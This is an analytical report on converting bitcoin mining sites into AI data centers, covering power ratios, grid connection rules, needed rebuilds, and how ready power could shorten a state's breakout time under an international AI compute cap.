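# Cryptocurrency mining sites converted into AI data centers, and what they offer a state in breakout

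## Bitcoin mines, AI data centers and the idea of breakout

Bitcoin mining is the computing work that maintains the ledger of the digital currency bitcoin and issues its new coins. Companies do this work in halls full of specialized machines. Together, these machines drew electricity at a rate of about 190 terawatt-hours a year in December 2025, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*. AI data centers are also halls full of specialized machines that use a lot of electricity. AI developers want more power than grids can connect quickly, and since 2024 a growing number of mining firms have been removing their mining machines and leasing the power to AI companies.

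These conversions also matter for arms control. Several groups have proposed international limits on the training of the most capable AI models. A state that decided to break such a limit would need somewhere to run its chips, and a mine already has a high-capacity grid connection.

### What a mine does

Bitcoin's ledger, the blockchain, grows by one block of transactions about every ten minutes. To add a block, a miner has to find a number (a nonce) that passes a test. The mining machine combines the nonce with the rest of the block's data and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking output of fixed length. The block is valid only if that output, read as a number, is below a target. Nobody knows a shortcut, so the machine tries one nonce after another. The *Digital Mining Industry Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2025) estimates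 that the whole network needed about 480 sextillion tries per block at the hashrate of late 2024. The first miner to find a valid nonce collects 3.125 new bitcoin plus the fees on the block's transactions.

A miner's share of the income depends on its hashrate, the number of tries it makes per second. But adding machines doesn't increase the total number of new coins, because the software resets the target every 2,016 blocks, or roughly two weeks, to keep blocks arriving every ten minutes. A firm that adds no machines while others expand therefore earns less. A firm can control the cost of each hash, most of which is electricity. The 49 firms in the Cambridge survey, which had nearly half of the world's hashrate, reported that electricity made up more than 80% of their cash operating costs. They paid a median price of $45 per megawatt-hour.

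Belov (2026), in *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20*, compares the daily revenue and power costs of two Bitmain mining machines at the prices of 6 December 2026. The newer one, an Antminer S21 XP, draws 3,645 watts and earns about $5.14 a day. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, its power costs $4.37, which leaves 77 cents to cover repairs, staff and the purchase of the machine. The older S19K Pro earns $2.28 and uses $3.31 of electricity, so its owner does better by switching it off. The S21 XP would also lose money at power prices above about 5.9 cents.

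Both machines run on ASICs, chips whose circuits can only compute hashes. In bitcoin's first years people mined on ordinary processors and then on graphics chips (GPUs), until ASICs made both unprofitable. Training an AI model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which a hashing circuit cannot do. Press accounts sometimes get this hardware wrong. Tully (2026), in *Meet ‘Captain Keel,’ the 37-year-old steering a Bitcoin miner*, wrongly describes the mines of the Canadian firm Bitfarms as racks of GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. A mine that turns to AI has to sell or scrap its mining machines, so conversion is far harder than it would be if they were GPUs. The mine keeps its land, its substation and its right to draw power.

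### The same megawatts in an AI data center

Engineers size both kinds of site in megawatts. Ignoring cooling, a 100 MW mine could run about 27,000 S21 XP machines. The calculation for an AI data center takes more steps because much of the power never reaches the AI chips.

Gross power is everything the site draws. Critical IT load is the part that reaches the computing equipment, after cooling, lighting and electrical losses have taken their share. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has estimated the ratios between these layers at peak operation, mostly from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems. Applied to a site with 100 MW of gross power, they give:

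| Layer | Ratio to the next layer down | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gross power | 1.4 | 100 MW |
| Critical IT load | 1.14 | 71 MW |
| Servers | 1.53 | 63 MW |
| AI chips alone | – | 41 MW |

The ratio of total facility power to IT capacity varies by site. The 96 data centers in Epoch AI's database have 19.6 gigawatts of total facility power and 15.1 gigawatts of IT capacity, a ratio of 1.3. When a company announces "100 MW" of critical IT load, the site needs 130 to 140 MW from the grid.

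Megawatts alone don't determine how much AI training a site can do, because each generation of chips does more computation per watt. Analysts therefore measure capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022. The H100 has a power rating of 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rating by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server and the network, which gives 1.27 kilowatts of IT load per H100. At that rate, the 71 MW in the table would power about 56,000 H100s. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a rounder and more generous conversion of 10,000 H100-equivalents per 10 MW, which would put the same site at 100,000. The lower estimate is better for actual H100s, while the higher one is closer for newer chips.

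Epoch AI puts the leading data centers of mid-2024 at 100,000 H100-equivalents, and xAI's Colossus 2, which it expected to be the most powerful of 2026, at 1.4 million. A single 100 MW mine refitted with recent AI chips could therefore come near the capacity of the mid-2024 leaders, but would have only about a fourteenth of Colossus 2's.

Installing AI chips in a former mine is harder than removing the mining machines. Those machines are shoebox-sized and work independently. Each one receives its share of the guessing from a central server and reports back, which requires only a modest internet connection. Chips that train a model together sit much closer to each other and must constantly exchange results over a fast internal network. interface's *From Chips to Grids* puts the power density of AI racks at several times that of older data center designs. Racks this dense often need liquid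 cooling piped directly to the chips. AI customers also expect backup systems that keep the servers running through a fault, whereas a mine that loses power only misses the coins it would have earned during the outage. Cambridge judges that conversion is out of reach for many miners because of the capital, expertise and permits it requires.

### Why miners turned to AI

Bitcoin's rules halve the reward for a new block roughly every four years. The April 2024 halving cut it from 6.25 bitcoin to 3.125, when miners' margins had already been shrinking for years. Cambridge calculated the gross profit per dollar of running cost for a hypothetical miner who pays $50 per megawatt-hour and always buys the most efficient machine the day it comes out. The median was $4.38 between the 2016 and 2020 halvings, $2.77 between the 2020 and 2024 halvings, and $1.71 from the 2024 halving to the end of that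 year. Belov's figures allow a rough update because they use the same power price, five cents per kilowatt-hour. By those figures, the S21 XP now makes about 18 cents of gross profit per dollar of electricity. That is one model on a day when mining revenue per unit of hashrate had just hit a record low, but margins have clearly fallen.

AI computing earns more than mining from the same electricity. Cambridge put mining revenue at $80 to $151 per megawatt-hour at the end of 2024, and the S21 XP in Belov's example earns about $59. A firm that provides the building and power for someone else's AI servers could take $120 to $400, and one that owned the chips and sold computing time could take $1,600 to $4,000. But AI sites also cost more to build. Cambridge cites J.P. Morgan estimates of $9 million per megawatt for hosting and $40 million with the chips included, while a megawatt of mining costs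 at most $1.2 million. Few miners have that much money, which is one reason conversions tend to begin with a long lease to a tenant.

Miners could earn the higher revenue because AI companies could not easily get power elsewhere. A new large grid connection can take years, and a mine already has one. Ben Gagnon, then chief mining officer of Bitfarms, told Tully that he concluded in late 2023 that the firm's power supplies were worth more than its machines. He was less sure who the customer would be until March 2024, when the miner Core Scientific agreed to rebuild a Texas facility for the AI cloud company CoreWeave. Bitfarms has since renamed itself Keel Infrastructure and is leaving bitcoin. Core Scientific will stop mining by 31 December 2026, according to PRISM MarketView's *CleanSpark and Core Scientific Bet Big on AI* (2026).

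Bitcoin miners have moved into AI quickly. In Cambridge's survey, AI and similar computing took up 0.46% of mining firms' power capacity. By November 2026, miners were earning a third of their revenue from AI (Daodu, 2026, *Bitcoin Miners Now Earn a Third of Their Revenue From AI*). That figure overstates AI's share of their power, because a megawatt-hour brings in several times more revenue from AI than from hashing. Most of their power may well still go to mining.

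### Compute caps and breakout time

A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the computation used to train an AI model, or on the chips that may do the training. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes a limit on the total computation behind a model. Koopmanschap and Barten note that negotiators could also set the threshold as a processing speed, which amounts to counting chips. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets a very low threshold, defining a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s need less than 30 kilowatts, including cooling, so one megawatt of converted mining capacity could power about 35 clusters of that size. A frontier training run needs a site thousands of times larger.

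Breakout is a state's open or secret move to do training that the agreement forbids. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it describes a dash for enough material to make a bomb. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) define breakout time as the time an actor would need to carry out a particular prohibited AI activity. One of their roughly 400 open questions is how long a state would take to build covert AI data centers, given its existing data centers and whatever controls its chips contain. They give no estimate, but say the answer matters a great deal if countries hold back each other's AI programs by threatening sabotage, since that arrangement only works if rivals can see what is being built. For a compute cap, it is more useful to define breakout time narrowly, as the time from the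 decision to break the agreement to the completion of the forbidden training run.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. At the start of the pause, the country behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stood still. Because computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, catching up would take only 5.74 months after two years. In Gan's example, cooperation stops being worth its monitoring costs once this window drops below 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9. The settings are illustrative, and Gan doesn't present them as forecasts. The model also treats computing capacity as a single growing stock and doesn't represent construction separately. Still, if the real margin is about that thin, saving two or three months on a building could decide whether the other side has time to respond.

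A state in breakout has to obtain the chips, house and power them, and then train the model. It can do the first two at the same time, so the total is roughly

breakout time ≈ max(time to obtain chips, time to house and power them) + training time.

Because of the "max", a mine's ready power shortens breakout only if power would otherwise be the slowest step. If a state needs a year to smuggle in enough chips and six months to build a hall for them, ready power saves it no time. But if it has chips in a warehouse, or can pull them out of data centers that inspectors are watching, power becomes the bottleneck, and each month that a mine saves shortens the total by a month until another step takes longer.

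Finke bases the proposed notice period for leaving a treaty on a case like this. A state outside the agreement, previously far behind, has acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build the facilities. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months, and the fastest completed build of a frontier data center took about four, so Finke recommends four months' notice. This assumes that build times won't change. Four months is already much faster than normal. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in "under two years", and describes even that as extraordinarily fast.

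Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably detect data centers larger than 10 MW, so a state that wanted to hide a large run would also have to disguise the site or split it up.

Housing and powering the chips is the step that mines could shorten. This step requires a site with a grid connection and a substation, a building with cooling and backup power, and a network to connect the chips. A mine supplies the site, the grid connection and usually the substation.

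## The grid connection and power contract a mine already holds

A company that wants to draw 100 MW at a new site has to apply to the local utility, wait for engineers to study whether the grid can carry the load, wait for lines and a substation to be built, and sign a contract for the power. The operator of a working mine has already done this for the mine's current load. The time saved by using the mine depends on the country and on whether the company could generate its own power instead.

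### From application to first power

Texas is a useful example because it hosts large mines and rewrote its connection rules in 2025 and 2026. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid in most of the state. Under Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, a company that applies to connect a large load must pay $100,000 for the connection study. According to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, it must also disclose whether it controls the site, whether backup generators could carry at least half of the load, and whether it is considering a similar project elsewhere in Texas that might replace this one. According to TheEnergyMag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026), developers have requested more than five times ERCOT's record demand of 85,508 MW, but are unlikely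 to build everything they have proposed.

The study simulates the grid with the new load attached, including on days of extreme demand and with important lines out of service. ERCOT used to study one project at a time. Under a framework that state regulators approved in June 2026, it will study projects of 75 MW or more in batches, Utility Dive reports. ERCOT planned to tell the first group, Batch Zero, in August 2026 how it had classified each project, and it expects to finish the group's transmission plan in fall 2027. Utilities must then build any new lines in the plan.

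A site of this size takes its power from high-voltage lines through its own substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Manufacturers make large transformers to order. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, puts the average wait in North America at more than two years, up from one year before the pandemic, and the longest waits at five years. If the nearest line has no spare capacity, the utility has to strengthen it or build another. American utilities built about 700 miles of transmission line a year from 2017 to 2021, down from 2,000 a year from 2012 to 2016. A developer can order transformers while the connection study is still running, so these waits can overlap.

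The supply contract sets the maximum demand, the price and the circumstances in which the supplier may cut the power. In Texas, a draft rule of March 2026 would also make it expensive to reserve power and not use it, by requiring substantial financial commitments from new loads of 75 MW or more (Boldt, 2026, *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*). If a developer withdrew or missed its milestones, the utility would deduct its costs from the developer's security, and the developer would forfeit 80% of the rest, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. The developer would get a full refund only after operating at the contracted peak for five years.

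Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American AI data center takes 30 months to build and start operating if it waits for a grid connection, and 18 months if it starts on its own generators. The 20 projects they drew from Epoch AI's database averaged 25 months on grid power and 13 on generators. They raised both figures because the queues have grown since those projects began and because the database may overrepresent unusually fast ones. Neither estimate includes early site selection and permitting. Once operating, a 100 MW site needs about another year to reach full power.

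Other countries are often slower. The table compares waiting times for a grid connection with estimated times from project approval to the first running chips. Both sets of figures come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who took the waiting times from the International Energy Agency and local reports and made the estimates themselves.

| Place | Wait for a grid connection | Approval to first running chips |
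| --- | --- | --- |
| United Arab Emirates | – | 22 months |
| United States | 1–3 years | 24 months |
| Northern Virginia | up to 7 years | – |
| United Kingdom | 5–7 years | 34 months |
| South Korea | – | 40 months |
| Germany | up to 7 years | 42 months |
| Netherlands | up to 10 years | – |

The right-hand column averages grid-connected projects with projects that generate their own power. A British data center can open sooner than the grid queue would allow by generating its own power. The estimates for countries other than the United States are less certain.

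A mine would save less time than these totals, because a company can put up its building while it waits for the grid. A better guide is the 12-month gap between American projects that waited for the grid and those that brought their own generators, which appears in both the raw averages and the adjusted estimates. The gap probably understates the value of ready power, since buyers also have to wait for generators. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that buying on-site power in the United States typically takes one to two years, that large turbines take two to three years or more, and that GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028. Fuel cells arrive in three or four months but cost much more. In Germany or the Netherlands, a working connection of this size could save several years.

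A recent land purchase gives another measure of the head start. Core Scientific (2026) paid about $233 million, or roughly $540,000 per megawatt, for land and power in Hunt County, Texas, where it expects about 430 MW of gross power and already has an approved ERCOT connection schedule. In the Carnegie financial model, a three-month delay costs the owner of a 100 MW data center $178 million, or nearly $600,000 per megawatt for each month. Core Scientific therefore paid about as much per megawatt for the site as one month of delay costs in the model. A delay would cost Core Scientific less, however, because the model assumes an owner who also sells the computing, while Core Scientific rents out powered buildings and keeps a much smaller share of the income. The comparison is also imperfect because the ERCOT schedule connects the site's power in stages.

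### Planned, contracted, energized and billable megawatts

Mining firms quote several kinds of megawatts, and the largest figure can be many times the smallest. Core Scientific's releases include most of these kinds. NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026) gives the newest figure for the company's billable capacity, 485 MW.

| Kind of figure | What it counts | Core Scientific's figure | Source and date |
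| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planned | Gross power the firm hopes to have, including generators it has not built | 4.5 GW | Core Scientific, May 2026 |
| Contracted | Gross power that utilities have agreed to supply | 1.2 GW | Core Scientific, June 2024 |
| Leasable | The part of planned power that tenants' equipment could use | 1.5 GW | Core Scientific, March 2026 |
| Leased | Capacity that tenants have signed for, whether or not it exists | 1.1 GW | Core Scientific, July 2026 |
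| Energized | Power available now, here for the tenant CoreWeave only | 350 MW | Core Scientific, March 2026 |
| Billable | Capacity that tenants have received and pay for | 243 MW, then 485 MW | Core Scientific, May 2026; NewsBTC, November 2026 |

In May 2026 the firm had plans for 4.5 GW and was collecting rent on 243 MW. The larger figure includes power for cooling, and the smaller one doesn't. If two-thirds of the planned power could go to tenants, as the company expects at its largest campuses, the firm would have 3 GW to lease, and 243 MW would be 8% of that.

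Even after power is energized, a data center may not be working yet. Core Scientific had energized about 350 MW for CoreWeave by the start of March, but two months later it was billing for only 243 MW. Leased capacity is further from completion. In July, Core Scientific (2026) reported 1.1 GW of leased capacity and was billing for 437 MW. The same release announced a partnership with the chipmaker AMD that could "support up to 2.5 GW", but the partnership's agreements covered about 530 MW.

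A site's planned capacity can be much larger than the power its mine already uses. In April 2026 Core Scientific announced that it would expand its campus at Pecos, in West Texas, to about 1.5 GW of gross power, five times the 300 MW that Bitcoin mining used there at the time. It could lease about 1.0 GW of the expanded total. The local utility had contracted to supply another 300 MW, and the remaining 900 MW or so would have to come mainly from generators that the company plans to install on site. At the same ratio of leasable to gross power, the mine's existing 300 MW would give tenants about 200 MW. The company expected the first AI capacity in early 2027.

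The energized power of a state's mines is the useful starting figure for breakout, because the state needs no tenant and can't train a model with power that is only contracted.

### How much of a mine's power AI servers could use

In June 2024 Core Scientific announced that its 1.2 GW of contracted power could yield nearly 500 MW for AI. According to a footnote, those 500 MW correspond to 700 MW of gross power. The 200 MW difference would go to cooling and electrical losses at the suitable sites. The other 500 MW or so of contracted power was at sites that the company did not count as suitable.

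Cooling and electrical losses limit how much of a mine's grid power can reach its computing equipment, and a government cannot remove this physical limit by order. Chips turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, and the pumps, fans and chillers that remove it need power too. Core Scientific's footnote implies 1.4 MW of gross power for each megawatt of critical IT load and its plan for Pecos implies 1.5 MW, close to Epoch AI's ratios of 1.3 to 1.4. A converted mine could therefore deliver between 67 and 77 of every 100 MW to its IT equipment. Good design and a cool climate reduce the loss.

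Core Scientific's choice of suitable sites was more of a business judgment, based on distance from major cities and fiber lines. A company that runs AI models for customers wants sites near them so that answers arrive quickly, and it needs good fiber to carry the traffic. Training at a single site depends less on the outside connection, since most of the data can arrive before the run begins and the chips exchange their results over the site's internal network. A remote mine that is poorly suited to serving a chatbot could therefore still be acceptable for training one. Poor fiber becomes a serious obstacle if a state wants to spread one training run over several mines, because the sites would then have to exchange results throughout the run.

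Within months, Core Scientific raised the share of its original power that it considered suitable for AI from 58% to 67%. In its results for the third quarter of 2024, it moved 100 MW from mining to AI, which brought AI to 800 MW and left 400 MW for mining, according to TipRanks' *Core Scientific reports Q3 EPS*. By 2026, the company said it was repurposing its remaining mining facilities "as circumstances allow". The sites' locations hadn't changed, so the change must have come from demand, better connections or a willingness to spend more on each site.

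Small size is a harder problem. At the earlier estimate of 56,000 H100s per 100 MW of gross power, a 10 MW mine could run about 5,600. A state would need about 18 such mines to match the 100,000 H100-equivalents of a leading data center in mid-2024, or about 10 if it had newer chips. Each mine would need its own cooling plant and staff, and fast links to the others. Small sites find commercial tenants because a tenant can serve customers from just one. Core Scientific, for example, delivered 16 MW to CoreWeave at a data center in Austin in 2024. But a state that wants a frontier model has to run many of them as a single system.

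As a rough rule, 100 MW of mining power would supply 42 MW of critical IT load if a state used only the kinds of sites that Core Scientific favored in June 2024, and about 70 MW if it used every site. The lower figure is based on one American firm's eight sites, all operating at the time, and could be too high for a country whose mines are mostly small.

### Supply that can stop

Many miners accept interruptible supply, which costs less because the supplier may cut it during shortages. A mine loses little in an outage, but commercial AI tenants want power at all hours, so a miner may have to renegotiate its contract or add backup generators before it can host them.

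Texas has put part of this bargain into law. Under Senate Bill 6, large, non-critical users on the transmission grid must accept disconnection during "firm load shed", Utility Dive reported in June 2025. This is an emergency in which the grid operator orders utilities to disconnect customers so that the whole grid doesn't fail. The requirement applies to loads connected after 31 December 2025, according to Butler Snow. An older mine therefore has an advantage over a new data center if regulators treat the rebuilt site as the same connection. Before connecting a new large customer, utilities must also have the equipment to cut it off, according to Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*.

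A separate provision of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* lets ERCOT make sites with backup generators either switch to them or reduce their load, once it has used nearly all the services it can buy on the market. According to the Legislature's official analysis, this applies only to generators that can carry at least half of the site's demand and can't feed power into the grid. An AI data center with enough backup power could keep training through the emergency.

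The law also creates a voluntary program that pays users of 75 MW or more to cut their demand. ERCOT has to give at least 24 hours' notice, and the customer must keep its demand reduced for the whole emergency. Foley & Lardner notes that customers who already reduce their load when prices rise cannot join, which would exclude many miners.

New data centers can now make a similar trade. The Texas framework of June 2026 offers large customers a way to connect if they let ERCOT curtail them when local lines are overloaded, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). A site with no grid connection generally falls outside ERCOT's process. In April, the Texas Secretary of State (2026) published separate rules for large loads beside existing power plants. In August 2026, regulators approved an AI data center next to a wind farm but refused to let it stay online while another load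 at the site was curtailed, Utility Dive reports.

In 2019 Québec's energy regulator, the Régie de l'énergie, set aside 300 MW for new cryptocurrency mining, on the condition that these customers reduce their load for up to 300 hours a year, or 3.4% of the time, when the utility, Hydro-Québec, asks them to. Demand in Québec peaks in winter, so the hours would probably come close together. If all 300 fell within a three-month training run, the run would lose 12.5 days, plus some time for restarts. Training software regularly saves its progress and can resume from the last save, so a pause with a few hours' warning would waste little finished work. A state could accept these terms even though a commercial tenant might not.

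Québec's rules also tie the power to a particular use. The regulator created a separate customer class for "cryptographic use applied to blockchains", and a mine that converts to AI no longer belongs to it. Since 2023 Hydro-Québec has also needed the provincial government's approval for new requests of 5 MW or more. In December 2022 British Columbia's government suspended new mining connections for 18 months. It later extended the suspension, and in October 2025 proposed making it permanent, along with a competition in which AI and data center projects would bid for a limited amount of power. Existing mines could keep operating, but a miner in either province can't assume it will be allowed to keep its megawatts if it stops mining.

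### What a government could waive

A government in breakout could set aside most of these rules in a day, because it wrote the customer classes, the limits on change of use and the order in which utilities disconnect customers. Deposits and disclosure forms wouldn't delay it. It could also move a favored project to the front of the grid queue. In the United Arab Emirates, officials can direct state-owned utilities to give AI infrastructure priority, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Permits can also move fast when the authorities want a project. In January 2025, Texas took 11 days to approve ten gas turbines for OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, which energized its first 147 MW within 13 months.

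The physical limits would remain. A transformer and the line that feeds it each have a maximum load. If a region is short of electricity, the government can keep an AI site running only by cutting off other users. Skipping the grid study would save months, at the risk of overloading a line or causing a blackout that foreign observers would notice. Fiber faces both legal and physical limits, because a government can waive the permits for a new cable but still has to lay it.

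These powers would help a new data center at least as much as a mine. Once the queue is out of the way, a mine's remaining advantage is the equipment already on the site, above all the transformers, and the power line that feeds them. China, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly produce, so power that is already connected would matter less there than in a country with a crowded grid. Aluminum smelters also have heavy-duty connections, but a country would lose metal and jobs by closing one, and little more than bitcoin by closing a mine.

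## What must be rebuilt before AI chips can run

A mine's substation can often stay, but most of the equipment between it and the machines has to change, because mining firms built their sites for hardware that needs little more than electricity and moving air. *Crypto mines are turning into AI factories* (Smolaks, 2025), an analysis for the data center research firm Uptime Institute, reports that many mines don't use ordinary server racks. Most have no backup power or cooling equipment, and some keep their machines outdoors with little more than a rain cover. *Converting a bitcoin data center into an AI-focused data center* (Eisenband, 2024) also finds that a typical mine lacks the reliable building, backup power and cooling that AI needs.

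### From the substation to the rack

*Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual route of power through a large AI site. Transformers lower the grid voltage, typically to 480 volts. The current then passes through a battery system that covers short interruptions. Distribution units then divide it among the racks, where metal bars feed the servers. Switchgear (large switches and circuit breakers) along the route lets operators isolate a fault.

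Mines have simpler electrical systems than AI halls. Their machines typically run at 208 to 240 volts, according to *From Bitcoin to AI* (Bajarin, 2025), an industry analyst's account of what mines lack. AI halls need 480 volts or more because each rack draws many times as much power. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed to deliver the same power and cuts the heat lost in a given cable to a quarter. A firm converting a mine therefore has to replace the smaller transformers near the machines, upgrade the switchgear and redesign the wiring.

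The substation may also need additions. Mines often depend on one or two transmission lines and a few large transformers, so a single failure can stop much of the site. Bajarin considers it fairly straightforward to add transformers if the site has space and the grid has capacity, but adding a second line can take years.

### Backup power and interrupted training

Mining machines work independently, so a machine that loses power doesn't hold up the others, but a training run needs all of its chips at once. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a study by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains why. Each chip processes its share of a small batch of training data, then the chips combine their results and update the model. No chip can start the next batch until all have finished the current one, so if one row of servers loses power, the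 rest have to stop.

Developers limit the damage by regularly saving their progress at checkpoints. Bajarin warns that a single power fluctuation can crash a multi-day run and corrupt its results, but a run with a recent checkpoint loses far less. On average, a sudden outage sets a run back by the length of the outage, plus the time to restart, plus half the interval between checkpoints. Suppose a state saves its model every hour, needs two hours to restart and has a one-hour blackout every week. Each blackout sets the run back 3.5 hours, so a 13-week run loses about two days, or 2%. Sudden power cuts can also break equipment, so the real loss would be somewhat larger.

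Brief voltage dips that mining machines tolerate may crash AI servers. Batteries inside the racks can respond within milliseconds, so an operator can cover these dips without a generator.

Commercial operators install much more than that. According to Bajarin, AI customers expect roughly 99.98% to 99.995% availability, which allows between 26 minutes and 1 hour 45 minutes of downtime a year. To achieve this, operators duplicate their power and cooling equipment and install an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries power the servers while generators start. They often size the generators at 1.2 to 2 times the critical IT load.

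The cooling needs backup too, because servers running on batteries during a power cut keep producing heat. For its first AI building in Ellendale, North Dakota, the mining firm Applied Digital planned two grid feeds and a store of 360,000 gallons of chilled water, Smolaks reports. Servers without batteries stop when the pumps do, so they need little backup cooling.

Backup systems can also disturb the grid. After a transmission fault in Virginia, data centers switched to their own power and 1,500 MW of demand suddenly dropped off the grid, according to Mohammadi and colleagues. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) lists ERCOT among the grid operators that now require large loads to ride through such faults.

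### Swings in power draw

Even when nothing fails, training strains electrical equipment in a way that mining doesn't. Mining machines run near full power around the clock, so a mine's demand stays steady unless its owner switches machines off. In a training run, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause together to exchange results. An Nvidia H100's power draw falls by 80% within milliseconds during these pauses, according to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a rack power supply that smooths the change. Power drops for longer when the cluster saves its work at a checkpoint. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) describes a steep fall, followed by a sharp rise tens of seconds later. Running a finished model for users doesn't cause similar swings.

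At the earlier example site with 100 MW of gross power, the AI chips alone draw 41 MW. If they all dropped by 80% at once, the grid would lose 33 MW of demand almost instantly. Real swings can be smaller, because software lets chips do some of their calculating while they communicate. But some grid operators strictly limit how fast large loads can change. Alberta's allows only 10 MW per minute and Denmark's up to 60, according to Song and colleagues. At Alberta's rate, a 33 MW drop would have to be spread over more than three minutes.

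The frequency of the swings matters as much as their size. Power lines and turbine shafts have natural frequencies at which small, repeated disturbances build up into large oscillations. Most of the variation in the training job that Choukse and colleagues measured was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Long transmission lines can resonate below 1 cycle per second, and neighboring generators can oscillate against each other at 1 to 2.5. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida with swings of about 200 MW caused oscillations that ended only when operators took the unit offline. By the calculation above, a 1 GW training campus could produce swings of 330 MW.

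A mine's substation may be large enough for an AI hall and still be unsuitable. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) warns that AI training can overwhelm local lines, transformers and protective equipment designed for smooth industrial loads. The connection agreement may also need to change. According to *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026), the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the continent's power grids, has pointed to limits on oscillation as a possible condition of connection. *EasyRider* reports that some new data centers have already failed to win approval because of the instability training can cause.

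Operators can smooth the load without rebuilding the substation. Software can give the chips dummy calculations whenever their power draw drops. Choukse and colleagues' version slowed the main training job by less than 5%, but it wasted electricity and tied up ordinary processors. Operators of Nvidia's GB200 systems can also use controls in the chips to limit how fast power changes and keep it above a set minimum. Batteries or other energy storage on site can absorb the remaining swings in power. Microsoft combines all three methods at its Fairwater data center near Atlanta, according to its *Infinite scale* (2025).

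A state in a hurry would probably start by using software to smooth its power swings. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* explains that the company could quickly deploy and test such software on machines it already had. Oracle considers the smoothing hardware in some newer Nvidia racks a poor long-term answer because it wears out in one to two years, but it would last through a training run of a few months. A government could waive its utilities' limits on power swings, but the swings could then damage its own generators. Choukse and colleagues note that isolated or constrained grids are especially sensitive, and many mines are in remote places.

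### Heat, floors and dust

Mines usually cool their machines with outside air, which fans pull through the building. In hot climates, the air may first pass through wet pads, where evaporation cools it. Air cooling works in mines because the heat is spread out. Bajarin puts a typical mining rack at around 10 kW and a rack of leading AI chips at 120 to 180 kW. Microsoft's Atlanta racks draw about 140 kW each.

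For racks that dense, operators pipe liquid to a metal plate on each chip. The liquid circulates between the chips and a cooling plant, which releases their heat outdoors. A mine has almost none of the pipes, pumps and heat exchangers for this, and Bajarin expects cooling to be the largest single part of the work at many sites.

Bajarin also writes that liquid cooling becomes mandatory above roughly 30 to 40 kW per rack, but *Prince George*, the mining firm IREN's page for a site in British Columbia, lists an air-cooled facility that can take racks of up to 70 kW. In March 2026, IREN (2026) announced agreements to buy more than 50,000 Nvidia B300s, which it would install in air-cooled data centers in British Columbia and Texas. An air-cooled mine can therefore host recent AI chips, but not the densest systems, which pack 72 chips into one liquid-cooled rack. IREN has been building a separate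 10 MW liquid-cooled data center at Prince George.

Air cooling can also save power in a cool climate. IREN reports an average ratio of total power to IT power of 1.1 at Prince George, while Epoch AI uses 1.3 to 1.4 for peak operation. If IREN's ratio held at full load, 100 MW of total power would supply about 91 MW to the servers. The share would be lower on the hottest days, when cooling uses the most power.

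Dense AI racks need little floor space. At 140 kW per rack, the 71 MW of critical IT load in the earlier example would fill about 500 racks, compared with 7,100 at mining density. But AI racks are heavier, and many mining warehouses have lightweight frames. Bajarin expects many of these buildings to need reinforcement or reconstruction before they can hold the racks, overhead cables and cooling pipes. A concrete floor laid directly on the ground would make the racks' weight easier to support.

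Outside air also brings in dust and moisture. Miners can tolerate some of both because their machines are cheap and run independently. An air-cooled AI hall needs better filters and humidity control. Liquid cooling makes the building easier to seal, since most of the heat leaves through pipes instead of an open wall.

AI chips are valuable enough that the site needs tighter security. IREN's order for 4,200 Nvidia B200s cost about $193 million with related equipment, according to TheEnergyMag's *IREN Doubles GPU Fleet With $193M Blackwell Purchase to Accelerate AI Pivot* (2025), and the company expected to fit 20,000 such chips within Prince George's 50 MW. At that price, each megawatt would hold about $18 million of equipment, at least 15 times the full cost of building a megawatt of mining capacity. The owner would want tighter control over who enters the building. A company that rents chips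 to several customers must also keep their software and data separate.

### The network between the chips

A mine's simple network can't carry the traffic of a training run, so the conversion team has to build a new one. Very fast direct links join the chips inside each rack. Switches and mostly optical cables connect the racks and let one server read another's memory without involving its main processor. The site also needs fast storage. Mohammadi and colleagues note that even brief delays in delivering training data can leave a whole cluster of expensive chips idle.

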